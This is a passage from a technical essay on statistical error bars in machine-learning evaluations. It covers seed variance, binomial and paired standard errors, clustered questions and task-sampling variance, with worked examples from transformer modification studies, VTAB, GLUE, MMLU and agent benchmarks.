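Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. Because the runs failed at such similar points, one unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation. SSMax and HyperConnections also failed, with one seed each.

Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size completed training, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.009 to 0.017. All seven comparisons use the same single baseline run, so an unlucky run would make every modification appear better. Seven wins by chance are therefore more likely than seven heads from seven fair coins, which have a probability of 1 in 128.

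For eight equally good models with one run each, the chance that the baseline scores lowest is 1/8, or 12.5%, not 1/128. The differences between the modifications and the baseline are correlated because they all contain the same baseline score. If every run has variance σ², each difference has variance 2σ² and any two have covariance σ², so their correlation is 0.5.

Averaging the seven differences reduces the noise from the modifications but not the noise from the baseline, so the average has a variance of σ² + σ²/7 and an SD of 1.07σ. Seven independent comparisons, each with its own baseline, would give an SD of 0.53σ.

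The modifications also overlap. Three of the seven include QK-Norm, and two include Selective Attention, which lets a model give less weight to distracting words.

The size of the gap is better evidence than the number of wins. The seven modified models averaged 0.5107 with an SD of 0.0028, and the baseline scored 0.4989. The Crawford-Howell test, with the baseline as the single case and the seven modified models as the control group, gives t = 3.95 with six degrees of freedom and p = 0.008. If all eight models were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the baseline would be unlikely to score this far below the others. So at least some of the modifications probably help at this size, but the test does not identify which.

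Repeating the 3-billion-parameter baseline would have been the most useful next step, because every comparison depends on it. Two more baseline seeds would have reduced the variance of each difference by a third. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their error estimate comes only from the smaller model, and they limit their claims to the direction of each difference. *ReScraper* also measured seed variance only at its smallest model size, citing the cost.

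When repeat runs would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* suggests using the SD of the scores at the last few checkpoints of one run as a substitute for seed noise, though the two can differ. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 3-billion-parameter setup had a checkpoint SD of 0.5 points, while three seeds of its baseline had an SD of about 0.25.

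Single runs are also weak evidence for how the seven modifications rank. Between the two sizes, Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination of QK-Norm with a different activation function rose from sixth to first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the sizes. Recalculating it from the printed scores gives −0.43, but with seven models neither value is close to significant. At the smaller size, six of the seven scores were within 0.003 of one another, which is about the typical difference between two runs of the same model.

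### Which results hold up

Sigmoid Attention, SSMax and AttnRes had the largest drops, scoring between 0.06 and 0.16 below the baseline. All three drops are significant whichever test is used, even with two degrees of freedom and a correction for 19 comparisons. HyperConnections scored 0.02 below the baseline, and this drop is also significant after correction if all methods have the same SD.

A significance test can rule out an unlucky seed but not a fault in the implementation or the evaluation. The results for Sigmoid Attention and SSMax call for some caution because their losses on held-out text were only 2% to 3% above the baseline's. The descriptions of their failures also don't match their averages. Zhao and colleagues report that Sigmoid Attention fell from 0.42 to near zero on LAMBADA and by 0.03 to 0.08 on each other task. Those drops add up to at most 1.30, but a fall of 0.161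 in the average requires a total of 1.93. For SSMax, they report drops of up to 0.025 on nearly every task. Its average could fall by 0.062 only if some other task fell much further, and the paper reports no such task.

Sequence length might partly explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues' version of Sigmoid Attention divides by the length of the text, and SSMax multiplies by its logarithm. Training always used sequences of 1,024 tokens, while many test questions are much shorter. The models could therefore predict long texts well and still do badly on the tasks. If so, the failures are real for these implementations but may not apply to the methods in general.

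The two repeated improvements also have reasonable support individually. Zhao and colleagues presumably chose Softpick and QK-Norm because of their first runs, so leaving those runs out and testing only the two later runs of each method against the baseline removes the selection problem. Softpick's later runs averaged 0.4918, almost the same as its first. QK-Norm's averaged about 0.490, judging from its published t and SDs, above its first score of 0.4882. Neither method shows the drop we would expect if its first run had been lucky. Welch's test gives p-values of about 0.02 for both, which remain just below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for two tests.

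The evidence on Softpick comes from a formula that differs from the original. Zhao and colleagues subtract 1/n from each softmax weight, where n is the number of words being weighed, and set negative results to zero. *Softpick* (2025) instead uses a denominator containing absolute values. That paper also reports that its 1.8-billion-parameter model generally did worse than one with softmax. Zhao and colleagues do not mention this result when they describe their experiment as a replication. QK-Norm has no such complication, and ranked second among the seven candidates at both model sizes.

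## VTAB and GLUE: error bars from test questions instead of seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, so they could not measure how much its score varies between runs. Many papers on large models have the same problem and compute the error bar from the test questions instead. The choice of test questions adds noise even to the score of a single finished model.

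Longjohn and colleagues calculated such error bars for VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. VTAB scores image models by their mean accuracy on 19 tasks. Some tasks use natural images, such as pictures of animals, some use specialised images, such as medical scans, and others are structured tasks, such as judging an object's orientation or depth. Researchers adapt each pretrained model to each task with 1,000 labelled images. The test sets range from 711 to 73,728 images.

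### From one task to nineteen

If a model's true accuracy on a task is p and the test set has N independently drawn images, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has variance p(1 − p)/N. At 70% accuracy, the SE is 1.7 points with 711 images and 0.17 with 73,728. For the average of 19 tasks,

SE = √(Σ p(1 − p)/N) / 19

This is the zero-covariance formula again, with question noise in place of seed noise.

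Longjohn and colleagues also used a bootstrap over test images. They drew the images separately for each task, so this method also leaves out covariance between tasks. The bootstrap should agree with the formula for a plain average, but it also works for quantities without a simple formula, such as a model's rank.

| Model | Natural | Specialised | Structured | Average, with 83.4% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
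| Sup-Rotation-100% | 73.6 | 83.1 | 55.5 | 68.0 (67.8 to 68.1) |
| Sup-Exemplar-100% | 73.6 | 83.1 | 54.7 | 67.6 (67.4 to 67.9) |
| Sup-100% | 73.4 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 66.4 (66.2 to 66.5) |
| Rotation | 53.7 | 78.6 | 57.3 | 60.4 (60.3 to 60.6) |

The unusual 83.4% level makes it easier to compare models by eye. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant at the 5% level. An 83.4% interval extends 1.39 SEs either side of the score, so two intervals of equal length just touch when the scores are 2.77 SEs apart, which is the usual threshold for a difference (1.96 × √2).

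The intervals of the top two models overlap. Their unrounded averages differ by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.8 after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The difference is not significant at the 5% level even without the correction, because the interval implies an SE of about 0.19 and so an uncorrected p-value of about 0.1. Both models are clearly better than Sup-100%.

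As with seeds, a small task can contribute much of the noise. The standard error of one model's average is about 0.13, and at 70% accuracy the task with 711 images would account for nearly half of the variance.

The VTAB leaderboard lists accuracies but not individual answers, so Longjohn and colleagues simulated answers that match the published accuracies. This is enough for one model's error bar, because the binomial variance depends only on the accuracy p and the number of test images N. However, a comparison of two models also depends on which images both misclassified, and the simulated answers don't preserve that information.

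### Why zero covariance is justified here

A fixed model's measured accuracy on a task differs from its true accuracy by an amount that depends only on which questions are in the test set. If the test sets for different tasks were drawn separately, these errors are independent and their covariance is zero. Models with high true accuracy on one task tend to have high true accuracy on others, but this correlation across models creates no covariance between a single model's sampling errors.

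A new seed produces a new model, whose true accuracies can all rise or fall together. This makes the zero-covariance assumption doubtful for seeds and explains why it failed so clearly for the Pythia models. Longjohn and colleagues describe the missing correlations between tasks as a limitation of their bootstrap. But they restrict their conclusions to models that are already trained and adapted, for which the limitation mostly disappears.

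Covariance between tasks remains when the tasks share test items. If two tasks use different questions about the same passages or images, an easy passage or image can raise both scores. VTAB takes two tasks from each of the image collections dSprites, CLEVR and smallNORB. Even perfect correlation within each pair would widen the error bar by only about 6%, because these test sets are large. The problem would be more serious for a single average over GLUE and SuperGLUE, which would count the same RTE questions twice. The bootstrap can account for this covariance by drawing the shared items once per bootstrap sample and using that draw for every task that contains them.

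### What a Bayesian prior adds

Longjohn and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats a model's accuracies on the different tasks as draws from a common distribution. They used a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, act like counts of imagined right and wrong answers. With Y correct answers out of N, the estimated accuracy for given α and β is

(Y + α) / (N + α + β)

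Estimates for small tasks therefore move towards the model's typical accuracy, which makes them less noisy, while estimates for large tasks hardly change. A Bayesian model can also include correlations between tasks explicitly.

The VTAB analysis used a prior that allowed a wide range of values for α and β. The resulting Bayesian interval for the difference between the top two models was −0.3 to 0.9, about a third wider than the bootstrap interval. With so little prior information, the two methods should give similar widths. The Bayesian interval may be wider because it predicts scores on a new test set, which would count the sampling noise twice and widen the interval by a factor of √2.

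A simulated example shows how much a strong prior can matter. Models A and B each answer half the questions correctly on two tasks, one with 10,000 questions and one with 20,000. On a third task with 200 questions, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. The true accuracies on that task are 50% for A and 52.5% for B. The bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points. The Bayesian interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, entirely below zero, which correctly indicates that B is better.

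However, the Bayesian method reached the right answer mainly because its prior favoured B. The prior gave each model about 4,000 imagined answers per task, with 50% correct for A and 52.5% for B. If both priors were centred on 50%, B's estimated lead would be about 0.1 points, with an interval of roughly 0.9 points either side, so the result would be inconclusive.

### Pairing by question

When two models answer the same questions, a comparison can use the difference between their scores on each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired SE for language models:

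SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The formula works like the one for pairing by seed, but this correlation is more dependable because some questions are hard for nearly every model.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score. If the two models are equally noisy, this means their scores have a correlation of about 0.5.

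Language models have a further source of noise, since they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The two variances add up to the total. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise, and pairing reduces the data noise. The gains are large on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

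| Comparison of two models | SE of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Miller's example understates the benefit of pairing. Miller assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Under these assumptions, pairing actually halves the variance, to 1/12. Miller then uses 1/9 to calculate that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. With 1/12, it takes 727.

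For VTAB, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the SE of the difference between the top two models from 0.19 to about 0.13. The lower limit of the corrected interval would then be close to zero, so there may be a real difference between these two models that the simulated answers don't show.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had the same problem with nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest was 0.8 points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its unpaired SE is 0.37, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.5, the SE would be 0.26 and the p-value about 0.002, which would still be significant after the correction. Chandrahas therefore treats three as an upper limit on the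 number of non-significant gaps.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends pairing to any number of models. It treats each score as the sum of a model effect, a question effect common to all models, and noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the question effect. For six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, pairing reduced the SE of the difference between the best and worst models from 1.6 points to 1.3, which implies a correlation of 0.37 between their scores.

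The gain from pairing was too small to change the number of significant differences, which stayed at five out of 15 pairs. Only three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pairing helped more in a single test of whether the six models differed at all, lowering the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

### Questions that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes the questions within a task are independent draws. Many reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered SE accounts for this by adding the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group. These are the covariance terms in the variance of an average, with questions in place of tasks.

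Miller calculated both SEs for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM contains each problem in ten languages. A correlation of r between ten equally noisy items inflates the error bar on their average by a factor of √(1 + 9r), so a ratio of 1.88 implies a modest correlation of 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

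When test questions come in groups, a bootstrap can draw whole groups instead of single questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests models with six paraphrases of each question and draws all six together. In a benchmark average, groups within one task increase that task's variance, and groups that span several tasks also create covariance between those tasks.

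### Adding seed noise to question noise

An error bar from test questions is the right one for choosing between two finished models. A claim that one training method is better than another must also account for variation between training runs. VTAB has one published result for each model, so its intervals cannot show whether the leading method would still lead after retraining. If the seed SD of a VTAB average were 0.2 points, similar to the SDs on GLUE, the difference between two single runs would have a seed SD of 0.28. Adding the variances from test questions and seeds gives a total SE of √(0.19² + 0.28²) = 0.34, so the lead of 0.3 would be less than one SE.

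For the mean over S independent runs on the same test set,

Total variance = seed variance / S + question variance

Increasing S does not reduce the second term, because every run is tested on the same questions. The seed variance should come from the directly measured SD of the average, but the zero-covariance formula is fine for the question variance.

On GLUE's development sets, question noise is probably larger than seed noise. RTE has only 277 development examples, so at 75% accuracy its binomial SE is 2.6 points. This alone gives an eight-task average an SE of 0.33 points, whereas the seed SDs of the GLUE averages described earlier were 0.20 to 0.27 points. The official test set has 3,000 RTE examples, which reduces RTE's contribution to 0.10 points.

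This matters for papers such as *GRADIEND*, which edits language models to reduce gender, racial and religious bias, and uses GLUE and SuperGLUE to check that the models keep their other abilities. On the GLUE development sets, sampling error from RTE's questions alone gives the difference between two models' average scores a 95% margin of 0.9 points if the comparison is unpaired. A loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed unless the comparison is paired by question.

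Adding the binomial variance to the seed variance double-counts the noise from answers that change between runs, because both figures include it. For RTE, the binomial variance is 6.8 and T5's seed variance is 1.9, so at least 4.9 comes from the choice of questions. That corresponds to a standard error (SE) of 0.28 points in the GLUE average. Combined with T5's seed SD of 0.235, the total SE is 0.36 for one run and 0.30 for the mean of five. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.28. The Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and questions together, gives a similar total without calculating each part separately.

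Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured the noise from both seeds and test questions. They reanalysed ten fine-tuning runs of language models that find names in text, tested on 61 datasets covering 51 languages. Within a dataset, the average seed SD ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 F1 points across models and training set-ups, and the average question SD ranged from 1.2 to 1.5. Leaving out either source would make the error bar too small in most of these cases.

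The error bar for the 61-dataset average comes from drawing scores independently for each dataset. This is reasonable when a separate model is fine-tuned on each dataset. But half of the set-ups fine-tuned a single network on all the datasets together, so one seed produced all 61 scores. A lucky run could then raise many scores at once, and the error bar leaves this out because independent draws assume zero covariance between tasks.

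### Generalising to new tasks

Error bars computed from seeds or test questions don't account for the choice of tasks. The top two VTAB models have the same rounded scores on natural and specialised images, so the leader's advantage comes entirely from the structured tasks, where it is 0.8 points ahead. Rotation is 7.6 points behind the leader overall but is the best of the four on structured tasks. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could therefore produce a different ranking, however many test images it had.

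If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the error bar can include the variation between them. Sälevä and colleagues found that this variation was much larger than the other two parts, with SDs of 6 to 14 points across the 61 datasets. To show its effect, they compared models on random sets of ten datasets. One lead of 2.0 points fell from 4.0 SEs to 1.35. Much of this drop comes from averaging fewer datasets. An average of ten is about 2.5 times as noisy as an average of 61 even if the choice of datasets makes no difference, which alone would reduce 4.0 SEs to 1.6. Another lead fell from 42 SEs to 3.6, far more than the smaller number of datasets can explain.

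The same distinction matters for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. In agent benchmarks, a "task" is usually a single test item that the agent attempts several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the mean success rate over M tasks with N attempts at each:

Variance = (τ² + q/N) / M

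Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the agent succeeded 48% of the time, and the SE depended heavily on what the authors allowed to vary:

| Calculation | SE, in points |
|---|---|
| New attempts at the same 20 tasks | 2.0 |
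| All 400 attempts treated as separate tasks | 2.5 |
| New tasks and new attempts | 7.3 |

The smallest figure is correct for a claim about these 20 tasks, and the largest for a claim about similar tasks in general. Even with unlimited attempts, the largest would fall only to about 7.1. The middle figure would be right if the agent had attempted 400 different tasks once each. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the formula treats tasks as independent random draws, which may not hold when a benchmark's designers choose them deliberately. VTAB's 19 tasks are hand-picked.

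Some leaderboards report only the smallest of these SEs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark's published intervals are based on repeated attempts at those tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap does not prove that a difference is non-significant, but the published intervals leave out important sources of noise.

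### Are the usual standard errors 40 to 60% too small?

Kaplan cites Messing for the finding that the SEs in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper gives 53 to 70% for two applications, judging whether AI responses are safe and rating their political ideology. The correct SEs there would be 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual ones.

In both applications, other AI models grade the answers, so these figures do not apply to benchmarks in general. Most of the missing variance comes from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. In the safety test, disagreement between graders about particular items accounted for 44% of the total variance. Testing more items with the same grader does not remove that grader's bias, so the usual interval can become narrower without becoming more accurate.

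VTAB, GLUE and MMLU score answers against fixed labels, so they have no such grader noise. For MMLU, Messing found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 91 to 93% of the time. If the estimates were unbiased and normally distributed, that coverage would mean the SEs were only about 8 to 14% too small.
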